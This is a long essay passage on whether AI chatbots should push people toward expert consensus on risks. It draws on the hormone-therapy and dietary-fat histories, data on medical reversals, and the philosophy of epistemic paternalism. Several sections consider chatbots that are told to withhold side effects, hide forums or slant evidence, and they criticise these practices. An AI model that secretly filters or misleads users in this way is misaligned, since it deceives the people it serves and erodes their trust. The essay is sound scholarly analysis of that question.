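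In a second trial, women who had had a hysterectomy, and so had no risk of womb cancer, took oestrogen alone. The oestrogen raised their risk of stroke but not of breast cancer or heart disease, according to The Medical Letter's *Label Changes for Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nonetheless put a boxed warning, its most prominent type of warning, on all oestrogen products, including low-dose vaginal creams that release very little hormone into the blood.

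Hersh and colleagues (2004) estimated that annual hormone prescriptions fell from about 90 million to 57 million within a year of the announcement. Use fell among women of all ages, although the average participant in the trial was 63 and only a third were in their fifties, when most women seek help for hot flashes.

### Age, timing and the new labels

Later analyses found that the effects of hormones depended a good deal on age. In 2025 WHI researchers looked again at the women who had moderate or severe hot flashes. Hormones increased cardiovascular disease among those over 70 but not among those in their fifties, and the results for women in their sixties were unclear. One plausible explanation is that oestrogen does less harm to arteries that are still healthy, but some of the support for this comes from a trial that measured the thickness of artery walls rather than heart attacks.

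The FDA announced in November 2025 that it would remove most of the boxed warnings, and in February 2026 it approved new labels for the first six products. The new labels no longer carry boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or dementia. Labels for drugs that circulate through the whole body now advise doctors to consider starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. Oestrogen-only products keep the warning about cancer in the lining of the womb.

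Many specialists welcomed the change. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, told Perrone that he could counsel a woman for half an hour, and she would then see the warning and become frightened. JoAnn Manson, whose research helped produce the original warning, also thought removing it was a good step.

The critics objected to how the FDA decided and to what its leaders promised. The Medical Letter attributes the decision to an advisory committee's analysis, but Perrone reports that FDA commissioner Marty Makary bypassed the standing committees and invited a dozen experts who overwhelmingly favoured hormones. Many consulted for drug companies or prescribed hormones in private practice. Makary then told reporters that hormones might improve women's health more than almost any other modern medicine, and cited figures suggesting they reduce heart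 disease and Alzheimer's disease.

Nanette Santoro, another WHI researcher, supported the new labels but not these claims. She said in Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* that follow-up studies of the older pills had found neither great harm nor great benefit. The FDA says randomised studies show fewer deaths among women who start hormones within ten years of menopause. Neither WHI trial found an effect on deaths overall, so that claim relies on results from younger women, who were a minority of the participants. The Medical Letter advises women not to take hormones solely to prevent heart disease or dementia. An AI that repeated Makary's claims in 2026 would be giving women nearly the same advice they got in 1995.

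### What misled the experts

Women who took hormones in the 1980s and 1990s tended to be richer, thinner and better educated than women who didn't. That difference alone can make a useless drug look protective. Suppose 5,000 well-off women each have a 2% chance of heart disease over ten years, and 5,000 poorer women each have a 6% chance. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second take a pill that does nothing, the 4,000 users will have 120 cases, or 3%. The 6,000 non-users will have 280, or 4.7%, so the pill will seem to have cut heart disease by more than a third.

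Researchers knew about this problem and adjusted for the differences they had measured, such as smoking and weight, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In the 1980s, Petitti and colleagues reported that women on hormones were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide and homicide, which no one believed oestrogen could prevent.

Healthier users only partly explain why the observational studies conflicted with the WHI. When Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it had been a trial, counting women from the time they started hormones, most of the conflict disappeared. They attributed much of the rest to differences in how long after menopause women started hormones and how long researchers followed them. The original analyses had largely missed heart attacks that happened soon after women started hormones, when HERS suggested the danger was greatest.

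In both cases, experts also relied on a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Hormones improved women's cholesterol, so doctors expected fewer heart attacks. But hormone pills also make blood more likely to clot, which a cholesterol test doesn't detect. Cholesterol was a better guide for dietary fat, since lowering it does prevent heart disease. But experts wrongly assumed that cutting fat in general would lower cholesterol enough to matter. The effect depended largely on what people ate instead.

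Finally, experts applied results to people the studies hadn't covered. Most of the early diet trials had enrolled men with heart disease, but the advice went to everyone. After 2002, doctors made the same kind of mistake when they warned women of 51 about hormone therapy based on a trial of women whose average age was 63.

### An AI loyal to consensus, 1985 to 2026

The table shows what a chatbot would probably have advised if it had always told people what most specialists believed at the time, and whom that advice would have affected most. It assumes that people would have followed the advice, which they often don't. The benefits and harms are judgements made with hindsight from the trials above.

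In some years, the chatbot's answer would have depended on whose view it took as the consensus. In 2015 the expert committee had dropped the limit on total fat, but the official guidelines still advised keeping fat between 20% and 35% of calories until the new edition came out in January 2016. By then, menopause specialists were already recommending hormones for healthy younger women with bad symptoms, but the boxed warning stayed on the packet for another decade.

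| Year | Advice on fat | Advice on hormones | Who would have benefited | Who would have been harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | Eat less fat of every kind, especially saturated fat | They relieve hot flashes and protect bones; the evidence on the heart conflicts | People who replaced butter with vegetable oil; women with severe symptoms | People who gave up nuts and oils for white bread and sugar |
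| 1995 | Get no more than 30% of calories from fat | Consider them after menopause, partly to prevent heart disease | People who cut saturated fat; women who avoided a hip fracture | Older women who had a stroke, clot or breast cancer because of the pills; people who replaced healthy fats with sugar |
| 2005 | Keep fat to 20–35% of calories and saturated fat below 10% | Don't take them to prevent disease; for symptoms, take the lowest dose for the shortest time | Older women who stopped or never started | Women in their fifties who endured severe symptoms out of fear |
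| 2015 | Replace saturated fat with unsaturated fat; don't worry about the total | Reasonable for most healthy women with bad symptoms who are under 60 or within ten years of menopause; not for preventing disease | Younger women with symptoms; people who went back to nuts and olive oil | People who took the end of the fat limit as permission to eat more butter |
| 2026 | The same, despite the government's pyramid | Much the same, despite officials' claims about heart disease and dementia | Younger women with symptoms; people at high risk of heart disease | Not yet known; long-term safety data on today's commonly used hormones are lacking |

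## How often expert consensus is wrong, and what follows

The histories of dietary fat and hormone therapy show that experts can agree on bad advice for years and that following it can harm people. They don't show how often this happens, since both cases are well known only because the advice changed. An estimate of how often experts are wrong also has to count the cases where their advice held up.

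### Counting reversals

A reversal is the abandonment of an accepted view or practice after better evidence contradicts it. Researchers who count reversals in medicine usually use a slightly different definition and count trials in which an established practice did no better than an older or lesser treatment. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, but most tested something new, and only 363 tested a practice that doctors had already adopted. The practice failed in 146 of those 363, held up in 138, and had inconclusive results in the other 79.

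"A Decade of Reversal" found that 146 of the 363 articles that tested an established medical practice contradicted it, which is the 40% people quote. Those 146 are 11% of all the articles about medical practice in the review. Neither percentage is the share of medical practices that don't work.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which weren't yet in use and so couldn't be reversed. Among the remaining 1,644 trials, the share is 24%. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or about 13%.

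All these percentages probably overstate how often accepted medicine is wrong. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits the website Science-Based Medicine, points out that by the time researchers test an established practice, somebody usually doubts it already. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them don't work. If researchers retest half of the bad ones but only one in twelve of the 900 good ones, they will publish 50 trials that contradict a practice and 75 that support one. The published reversal rate will be 40%, although only 10% of the practices are bad.

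Some of the reversals are also doubtful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded, when peer reviewers asked whether their definition was too loose, that an "established" practice could be anything from somewhat used to nearly universal. Their list includes fitness trackers for weight loss, which were more a popular product than a settled medical view. It also includes regular mammograms for women in their forties, because a large trial found no statistically significant fall in breast cancer deaths. Yet the women offered screening had 17% fewer of these deaths, and the result was compatible with anything from 34% fewer to 4% more. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force went back to recommending mammograms from age 40.

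Other researchers have tracked whether official advice lasts. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines against the next edition and found that 80% were still there, 11% were missing and 9% had been weakened or reversed. Only two (0.3%) were reversed outright, according to Medical Xpress (2014). *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) found 11 reversals across 129 guidelines, but excluded cases where new advice had replaced the old.

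These figures are probably too low, because bad advice stays in a guideline until somebody tests it. Novella cites a finding that the typical cancer practice on the reversal list had been in use for nine years before a trial contradicted it, and one had been in use for 50.

Nobody can therefore say what share of medical consensus is wrong, and the share for beliefs about risk may be different. Many of the reversed practices were hopeful guesses that a treatment would work. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although few trials had studied them in stroke patients. In a later, large trial, the stockings made no difference to clots and caused more complications. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable findings, told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had adopted many such practices long ago on thin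 evidence or none. Far more evidence supports the belief that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism.

### When the doubters were wrong

In the 1950s Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. He suggested that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. His objection was serious, and a similar one later proved partly right about hormone therapy, since the women who took it were healthier to begin with.

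A hidden cause was not a plausible explanation for the link between smoking and lung cancer because the difference in risk was too large. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that a hidden cause, such as a gene, could produce that difference by itself only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. No one has found such a gene, and it would not explain why people who quit see their risk fall relative to those who keep smoking. Hormone users seemed to have about half as much heart disease as other women, and it is easy to imagine a twofold difference in wealth or health between the two groups. An outsider in 1995 could have seen from this that the case against smoking was much stronger than the case for hormones.

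The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism became famous through a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the journal retracted in 2010. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found that those who got the vaccine were no more likely to have autism than those who didn't.

People who doubted global warming in the 1990s had what looked like good evidence, because satellites showed almost no warming in the lower atmosphere. Other researchers then found that the satellites had been slowly losing height and that the time of day at which they took measurements had drifted. The corrected records show that the lower atmosphere has warmed and the stratosphere above it has cooled. Carbon dioxide should cause both changes, whereas a brighter sun, the doubters' favourite alternative, should have warmed both layers.

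These three cases were hand-picked, like the fat and hormone cases, so they can't establish how often expert consensus is wrong either. But they show that a person who distrusts every consensus because some have failed will also make serious mistakes.

### Can anyone tell which claims are secure?

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that outsiders can identify scientific claims that will last by looking only at the scientists, without assessing the evidence. He calls a claim "future-proof" if the scientists who study the subject form a large, international and diverse community, and at least 95% of them would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned.

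The standard applies to precise claims rather than whole subjects. Scientists still have plenty to learn about how smoking causes cancer, but they are unlikely to discover that it doesn't.

Neither of the two medical histories is a clear counterexample. Experts openly disagreed about fat in 1980. In the 1990s most specialists may have believed that hormones protect the heart, but probably fewer than 95% of them would have called it a fact when no large trial had tested it.

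Nineteenth-century physics is a harder case, because physicists then were confident of laws that relativity and quantum theory later overturned. Vickers excludes it on the grounds that the physicists were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. In *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three critics, he defends such a strict standard by saying he claims only that any consensus that meets it is secure, not that every secure consensus will meet it. That is logically sound, but a perfect record is less impressive if he can exclude a failed consensus afterwards because its members were too alike. It is also hard to see why a more varied group would have doubted Newton before anyone had the experiments that contradicted him. Vickers suggests that more women would have made the group more cautious, but one of the two studies he cites for this is about people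 trading shares.

Another problem is that many of the claims that pass his test have had little time to be proven wrong, because most scientific communities became large and international only in the past few decades.

The test is still useful as a rough filter. The claims that smoking causes cancer and that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism would very likely pass, while much dietary advice would not. An AI would struggle to apply the test, though, because it depends on surveys that often don't exist. Vickers wants to set up an institute to run them. He noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could list the conferences where experts on a topic meet, but couldn't determine what a mass survey of those experts would find. Today's models are much stronger, but they still can't supply the missing survey results.

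### Nine corrected beliefs for each one spoiled

Many of the claims people argue about would fail Vickers's test, so an AI that promoted the consensus on them would sometimes spread mistakes. It could still do more good than harm. Suppose the consensus is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no claims, and on each claim the AI persuades 1,000 people who disagreed. The AI would correct 90,000 false beliefs and replace 10,000 true beliefs with false ones.

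Whether this is worth doing depends on what the beliefs lead to. If a corrected belief brings a benefit G and a spoiled one a loss L, the average result for each person persuaded is

0.9G − 0.1L

This is positive as long as L is less than nine times G. If the consensus is right with probability p, the break-even ratio of L to G is p/(1 − p), which is 4 at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

Nine-to-one odds that experts are right are more than enough reason to trust them when wrongly trusting them is about as harmful as wrongly distrusting them. Sometimes wrongly trusting them is much worse. Suppose experts agree that a new drug for morning sickness is safe for the baby. A woman who wrongly distrusts it will have weeks of avoidable nausea, but if she wrongly trusts it, her child may have severe birth defects, as happened with thalidomide. Those defects are far more than nine times as bad as the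 nausea, so being 90% sure the drug is safe isn't enough.

The average also leaves out how the mistakes are distributed. If the AI persuades many people of the same false claim, their errors can be worse than the same number of unrelated errors.

### Why 90% may be too high

If experts are right about 90% of claims, an AI that persuades people to agree with them may still correct fewer than nine beliefs for each error it introduces, because people may dissent more often where the experts are wrong. For example, patients sometimes notice a side effect before researchers do. Suppose 100 people dissent on each of the 90 claims the experts have right, and 300 on each of the ten they have wrong. An AI that persuaded all of them would correct 9,000 beliefs and introduce 3,000 errors, or three corrections per error.

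On many subjects, experts also have weaker evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reports that in several areas of heart medicine, including rhythm disorders and valve disease, only 3% to 9% of guideline recommendations have the highest level of evidence. The evidence on social policy is even weaker. *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, by Lian, Wang and colleagues, found that most reviews in a well-known series on social policy research didn't rate how certain their evidence was, and those that did mainly rated it low or very low. Some of the persuasion experiments were about economic policy, where controlled trials are often impossible. When experts share sources and methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of experts working independently.

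Thin evidence or real disagreement among the people who study a question should lower the 90% figure, but public controversy alone should not. Many Americans doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming, but very few climate scientists do, so 90% is too low for that claim.

### Aiming for the experts' confidence

The arithmetic so far has treated every belief as a yes or a no, but both experts and the public hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. Suppose calibrated experts give a claim an 80% chance of being true, which means that about 80% of such claims turn out to be true. We can score a person's belief by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then squaring the difference between that number and the person's confidence that the claim is true, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it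 is false, for an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The table gives the same calculation for other people.

| Confidence in the claim | Error if true | Error if false | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The person who matches the experts does best. A chatbot that pushed everyone to certainty would still help the person at 20%, whose expected error would fall from 0.52 to 0.20, and it would slightly help the person at 50%. But it would harm anyone who started between 60% and 100%, because they already roughly agreed with the experts and would become too sure.

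An AI that tries to change beliefs at all should therefore aim for the experts' level of confidence. That sometimes means making people less sure of a view the experts share. Experts are close to certain that the autism claim is false, so making people who call it "probably false" more certain does little harm. Making people that certain of a claim experts think is only likely would be a mistake.

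Moving people toward expert consensus can make their beliefs less accurate if the experts are poorly calibrated. If claims that experts rate at 80% are true only 60% of the time, someone who adopts the experts' estimate has an expected squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for someone who stays at 50%.

Experts rarely publish their confidence as a percentage, but in medicine they often grade their evidence. Under GRADE, a widely used system described in *Heart Failure Management in 2023*, "high" certainty means that further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and "moderate" means that it is likely to have an important effect on that confidence. Grades like these give some indication of which advice will last. In the heart guidelines that Neuman and colleagues studied, 90.5% of the recommendations backed by several randomised trials survived into the next edition,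 compared with 81% of those backed by one trial or by observational data and 73.7% of those backed by opinion. An AI couldn't use these percentages as its confidence that a recommendation is true, because a recommendation can survive a revision and still be wrong. But it could tell people what kind of evidence supports the advice.

One of the reversals Gholami and colleagues found shows why it would help for a chatbot to describe the evidence behind a recommendation. In 2010 an American guideline suggested that doctors consider the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, because fewer patients had died on it than on a placebo in a single trial. The 2018 edition withdrew its support, citing nine trials in which the drug had not improved short-term survival. A chatbot that told a patient in 2010 that experts recommended the drug would have made its benefit sound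 well established. If the chatbot had instead said that one trial had found fewer deaths and nobody had yet confirmed the result, its answer would have been accurate, and the later trials would not have changed that.

The same approach would have served women well in 1995. A chatbot could have told them that many doctors thought hormone therapy protected the heart but that no large trial had tested this. Ignoring the experts would have been a worse policy. A woman who refused hormones because experts are often wrong would have avoided some risk, but the same reasoning might have led her to keep smoking.

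## Epistemic paternalism: improving beliefs without asking

Even if an AI is right about the evidence and appropriately confident, it may be wrong for it to change the mind of someone who never asked it to. Philosophers discuss this worry as epistemic paternalism. Ordinary paternalism restricts people's actions for their own good, as seat-belt laws do. Epistemic paternalism interferes with how people find things out, in order to improve what they believe or know.

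Most of the debate defines epistemic paternalism using three conditions from Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). The interferer limits someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims at least partly to make them epistemically better off, for instance by giving them more true beliefs. Croce explains in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority* (2018) that the last condition concerns the interferer's purpose. A well-meant interference that leaves someone more confused is still paternalistic, though probably unjustified. An interference that the person would have welcomed is also paternalistic if they weren't consulted.

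### The judge and the jury

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991. His main example was a judge who keeps a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury. Sharing all the evidence normally helps people reach the truth, but jurors may give past crimes too much weight. Goldman wrote that rules excluding such evidence protect jurors from their own "folly" (quoted in Pritchard, 2013, *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*).

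Withholding evidence from jurors can make their beliefs more accurate if they would give it too much weight. Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that a man is guilty at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and his criminal record should double those odds, raising the chance to 33%. If jurors who learned of the record would multiply the odds by 20 instead, they would end up at 83%. Without the record they stay at 20%, which is too low but much closer to 33%.

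Even the jury example is only partly about the jurors' own good. Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that defendants benefit most. In their introduction to the essay collection *Epistemic Paternalism*, Bernal and Axtell (2020) describe jurors as accepting, along with the role, that they won't hear everything. A parent using a search engine has not agreed to have information withheld.

Goldman concentrated on withheld evidence. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, finds that too narrow, because people can interfere with an inquiry in many other ways. A doctor can tell a patient a result the patient asked not to hear. A teacher can stress one virtue of a theory and not mention another, or present facts in an order that favours one conclusion. Jackson also prefers "without consent" to "without consulting", since someone who asks, is told "no" and interferes anyway is surely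 being paternalistic. She suggests that the interference must also be intentional and significant, since otherwise a talkative neighbour might count as a paternalist. She admits that "significant" is vague, and much of the disagreement about AI is over what counts as significant.

### Which uses of AI are paternalistic

When the mother in Pennsylvania asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine causes autism, answering her is not paternalistic, because she chose the question. It becomes paternalistic if the chatbot has instructions to leave out a real side effect in case she makes too much of it. She would then, without knowing it, be in the same position as Goldman's jurors.

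Correcting someone is usually too slight an interference to count as epistemic paternalism under Jackson's definition. When the chatbot wrote the mother's email to the nursery, it also told her, unasked, that the autism risk isn't real. But she could ignore the correction, and she still got her email. The interference would be significant if the chatbot refused to write the email until she had read the evidence. It might also be significant if the chatbot repeated the correction every time she mentioned her son's health.

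Whether persuading a parent is paternalistic depends on what she has agreed to. If she asks a chatbot to argue her out of her fears, she has consented to persuasion. If a clinic's chatbot offers to answer her questions but has instructions to change her mind, she has consented only to having her questions answered. Arguments can be paternalistic even though she is free to reject them. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (Joshi, 2025) cites the philosopher George Tsai's example of a father who wants his daughter to study law rather than philosophy, and who overwhelms her with reasons because he doesn't trust her to decide for herself. A chatbot could do the same to a parent for as long as she kept the conversation open.

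Arranging is the most likely of the four to be paternalistic, because she can't see it happening. But ranking some results above others isn't objectionable in itself. A search engine has to put something first, just as a school cafeteria has to put some food at eye level and might as well choose the healthy food. Jackson thinks "nudges" like this may be a rare kind of epistemic paternalism that is easy to justify. Moving a hospital's page to the top of the results is a nudge, but removing the worried parents' forum altogether is closer to what the judge does. Joshi suggests that experts avoid paternalism if they give a representative summary of the evidence and keep the rest reasonably accessible. He isn't sure about cases where they mention an awkward finding only in footnote 38.

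All of this assumes that whoever gives the instructions wants the mother to have better beliefs. A company that hid the forum to please an advertiser would not be acting paternalistically and would have even less excuse.

### Bias, overconfidence and constraint

Ahlstrom-Vij's defence of epistemic paternalism starts from the premise that human reasoning is biased. Joshi thinks people are better at judging evidence than this suggests. He compares biases to optical illusions, which are real but don't show that eyesight is generally unreliable. Ahlstrom-Vij could accept the comparison, because he only needs people to go wrong in predictable ways on some questions. Kahan's experiment with the gun-control table found one such question. But anyone who wants to interfere has to find the bias on each question separately, because disagreeing with experts doesn't prove that people are biased.

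His second premise is that people won't correct their own biases, because they are overconfident. They can see why others should take advice or use reasoning aids, but each person thinks he is an exception. Croce gives the example of a health department that makes doctors use statistical models for diagnosis, to stop them from overestimating their abilities.

The obvious objection is that officials make mistakes too. Joshi cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts on geopolitics predicted events no better than laypeople, and the people who predicted best held their views more tentatively. So the officials who are most eager to correct the public may be among the least reliable. Ahlstrom-Vij's best reply is that people can check the officials' claims. For example, a hospital can test whether the models diagnose patients more accurately than its doctors do. That is a good answer where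 results come quickly, but it would not help much with rare disasters such as a leak at the gas depot.

From these premises Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that it is sometimes right to constrain people's inquiries from outside without their consent. He writes that "less is quite often more" when it comes to freedom of inquiry. But the conclusion doesn't follow if people would accept help that worked just as well. In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) accepts the courtroom case but argues against extending it to subjects such as public health and climate change, because jurors have one fixed question to answer, while other people's questions change as they learn.

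Simpson imagines a man who overhears a library visitor looking for books on the Vietnam War and hides the least reliable one from her. She might have become curious about a related topic for which that book was a good starting point. If he had asked what she wanted to know, he could have taken that into account, and he would have been helping her rather than interfering.

A defender of paternalism can reply that the most overconfident people will refuse help. Some presumably will, but that only supports constraining them after an offer of help has failed. Consulting millions of people one by one would have been impractical in 2013. A chatbot can now ask each of them what they want to know, so impracticality is a weaker excuse for not consulting them.

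Ahlstrom-Vij thinks an interference to improve people's beliefs is justified if it meets two conditions. Under the burden-of-proof condition, which Croce quotes, the interferers must be able to show from the evidence that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit", compared with the relevant alternatives. Under the alignment condition, reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as justice or health, must favour the interference or at least not count against it.

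Emma Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* quotes his example of why improving beliefs isn't enough. A government might control the news and schools so completely that it could remove all misleading information from public view. Its citizens might become much better informed, but there could still be very strong reasons against giving it that control.

Bullock thinks the alignment condition is too strict. People have a claim to decide whether others interfere with them, so there is always at least one reason against interfering. Yet interference sometimes seems right. In one of her examples, Daphne is pregnant and fears that her child will have Tay-Sachs disease, a serious inherited illness, but has decided not to learn her test result. Her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the gene. Telling her would override her decision but end months of needless worry.

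Bullock would therefore weigh the reasons on both sides. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that his condition has exceptions but thinks they are unusual, and he doubts that anyone can reliably weigh such different goods against each other. Bullock's approach seems better for a doctor with one patient, but Ahlstrom-Vij's stricter condition is safer for an agency whose chatbot talks to millions, because without it the agency could override people's wishes based on benefits it had estimated itself.

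### Why better beliefs are worth having

Bullock's main challenge to epistemic paternalists is to explain why improving someone's beliefs is valuable. One answer is that true beliefs help people live well, but that makes epistemic paternalism only a special case of ordinary paternalism, and concern for people's wellbeing can also justify making their beliefs worse. For example, American officials have exaggerated the dangers of drugs to keep people from trying them, and doctors have given patients sugar pills. Some research also suggests that an inflated view of oneself helps prevent depression.

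The other answer is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Bullock imagines someone playing physics lectures to you while you sleep, so that you learn quantum mechanics without noticing. You have no interest in the subject, and the knowledge makes no difference to your life. Even if this worked, you would have good reason to complain. So the value of knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough to justify the interference.

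Supporters of using AI on risk beliefs give the first answer, because their argument is about preventable deaths. They therefore need a separate reason to rule out useful lies. If exaggerating the danger of measles persuaded more parents than the truth did, an argument based only on saving lives would support exaggeration. Supporters can reply that parents would eventually find out and stop trusting health advice. That is quite likely, but the case for honesty then depends on predicting that parents will find out.

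*Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) defends a narrower kind of paternalism against Bullock. Croce thinks an interference can be justified if it makes a person more autonomous, even if it makes her somewhat less happy. In his example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes conspiracy theories about the CIA, and she has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject. Mary invites her to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories and articles on how closed communities sustain such beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is right to do this, even if it damages Sarah's relationships at home, because Sarah can now judge for herself. The sleeping physics student does not gain this kind of independence.

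Croce's reply would justify some uses of AI but not others. A chatbot that showed Sarah how to check the village's claims might well make her more independent. A search engine that secretly hid the village's websites would leave her just as dependent on what other people let her see, even if her beliefs became more accurate.

### Who may interfere

Goldman held that only experts could justifiably interfere with other people's inquiries. In his 2018 paper, Croce argues that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify such interference. He imagines a brilliant mathematician who finds a student working on a problem that someone else solved long ago. She tells him the answer at once, so he loses the chance to work it out and understand it properly. She knows the subject but has paid no attention to what he needs.

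In Croce's other example, two recruiters, Emma and Frank, must choose 40 candidates from 200. Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women, so she gives him the applications with the candidates' identities hidden. She is justified because she knows what is going wrong with his judgement, not because she has any special expertise. Croce concludes that an interferer must be better placed than the other person in some relevant way, but must also understand that person's needs and weigh the reasons against interfering. If Frank were so suspicious that the trick would destroy his trust in her, Emma shouldn't do it.

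An LLM has much more information about vaccines than most parents do, but it may have none about a particular parent beyond what she types. In the Chinese trial of an HPV vaccine chatbot, parents asked about cost and booking as well as safety. A chatbot that responded to every parent with reassurance, as if all of them were frightened, would have made the mathematician's mistake.

Croce extends his account to institutions, though he expects an interference to be harder to justify when it affects hundreds or thousands of people. He also holds that an institution can be sensitive to people's needs only if the people who design its procedures are. If so, the agency or company that writes a chatbot's instructions would itself need the standing to change beliefs with it. It can't get that standing from the vaccine researchers whose findings it uses, since they have probably never considered how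 to talk to a worried parent.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Much of the argument for correcting vaccine beliefs is about protecting third parties, so it isn't paternalistic. If the mother in Pennsylvania has had the measles vaccine herself, her mistaken fear of it mainly endangers her son and any baby at his nursery too young for a first dose. Someone who tries to change her mind for the children's sake is improving her beliefs only as a means of protecting them. Croce makes the same distinction about a biased recruiter. Even if a colleague may not interfere with him for his own good, she may do so because the candidates have a right to a fair assessment.

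An agency that claims to help the mother has to show that her beliefs become more accurate, but if it claims to protect children, it has to show that the children become safer. A change in parents' beliefs doesn't prove that. Of the two HPV vaccine trials, only the Chinese one, where vaccinations and bookings rose, gives much support to the claim of protecting children.

The risks also differ in who bears them. Nearly all the harm from one person's carbon emissions falls on others. A woman deciding whether to take hormones in 1995 was mainly risking her own health. Avoiding genetically modified food does little harm to anyone, so neither protecting others nor protecting the person who avoids it is a strong justification for changing beliefs about it.

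Most people accept stronger measures to protect others than to protect someone from herself. But those measures need not involve changing anyone's beliefs. A school that requires the measles vaccine openly restricts what a mother can do, and she can object to the rule or challenge it in court while thinking whatever she likes. If a search engine hides a parents' forum from her, she can't object unless she knows it has done so, though hiding the forum may seem gentler because it doesn't force her to do anything.

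The aim of protecting others can also tempt people to mislead, because they don't have to claim that those they mislead will benefit. Joshi discusses an argument by the philosopher Stephen John that scientists can be justified in making somewhat misleading statements, or withholding certain findings, if this leads more people to accept the main conclusions of climate science. Part of the rationale is that public support makes it easier to limit climate change, which would help everyone. That is a serious reason, but on its own it would justify misleading people whenever the cause was important enough.

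### Effects on other beliefs

An interference can correct one belief and damage another. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory whose pollution harms people who never bought its products. In his example, Mustard wants Peacock to believe, correctly, that Wadsworth killed Green. He doesn't tell her that someone saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening, because Peacock is prejudiced against Scarlett and would give the sighting too much weight.

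But Peacock knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Mustard had told her about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Mustard has given her one important true belief and prevented her from forming another.

Mustard went wrong because the effect of a piece of evidence depends on what else a person knows. A chatbot has an advantage over him because it can ask people what else they know. But Peacock probably wouldn't have thought to mention Scarlett's debts in a conversation about a murder.

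Suppose a health agency tells its chatbot not to mention that the measles vaccine occasionally causes a fit brought on by fever, because parents might connect it with autism. The omission may keep their beliefs about autism accurate. But a father whose daughter has such a fit a week after her vaccination won't know that this is a known and usually harmless reaction. He may think she has epilepsy, or conclude that the agency lied to him about autism too.

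Joshi also describes a conservative who suspects that climate activism is a pretext for more regulation. Telling her about green jobs and exports may make her more willing to accept that humans are warming the planet, but it may also leave her with the false belief that cutting emissions costs little or nothing. The chatbot in the experiment by Czarnek and colleagues sometimes tried to remove economic worries. A chatbot that does this could make people more favourable to climate policy while misleading them about its costs. A survey with questions only about the climate wouldn't detect that they had been misled.

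Joshi argues that experts are badly placed to foresee such effects because their expertise is narrow. A climate scientist who withholds a finding can't easily tell what it would have meant for an economic question, and if she tries, she is working outside her field. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, was outside his when he later claimed that high doses of vitamin C could cure cancer.

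Spillovers could in principle be good as well as bad. Joshi replies that people usually draw sensible conclusions from new evidence, so withholding some of it will usually make their other beliefs worse. This is convincing about withholding, the kind of interference he concentrates on. But by the same reasoning, giving people a relevant fact they hadn't asked for should tend to improve their other beliefs. His argument therefore counts against an AI that hides evidence or selects only the facts that help its case, but it hardly applies to one that volunteers a fair summary.

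The interference would also have to last much longer than a trial. Jurors can read whatever they like after the verdict, but a government protecting the public from misleading evidence would have to filter information for as long as that evidence was around. If people discovered this, they would probably trust experts less. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, a paper about misinformation on COVID-19, describes such paternalism as "a sword without a hilt" because it may work but nobody can use it without serious risk.

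### What an AI deployment would have to show

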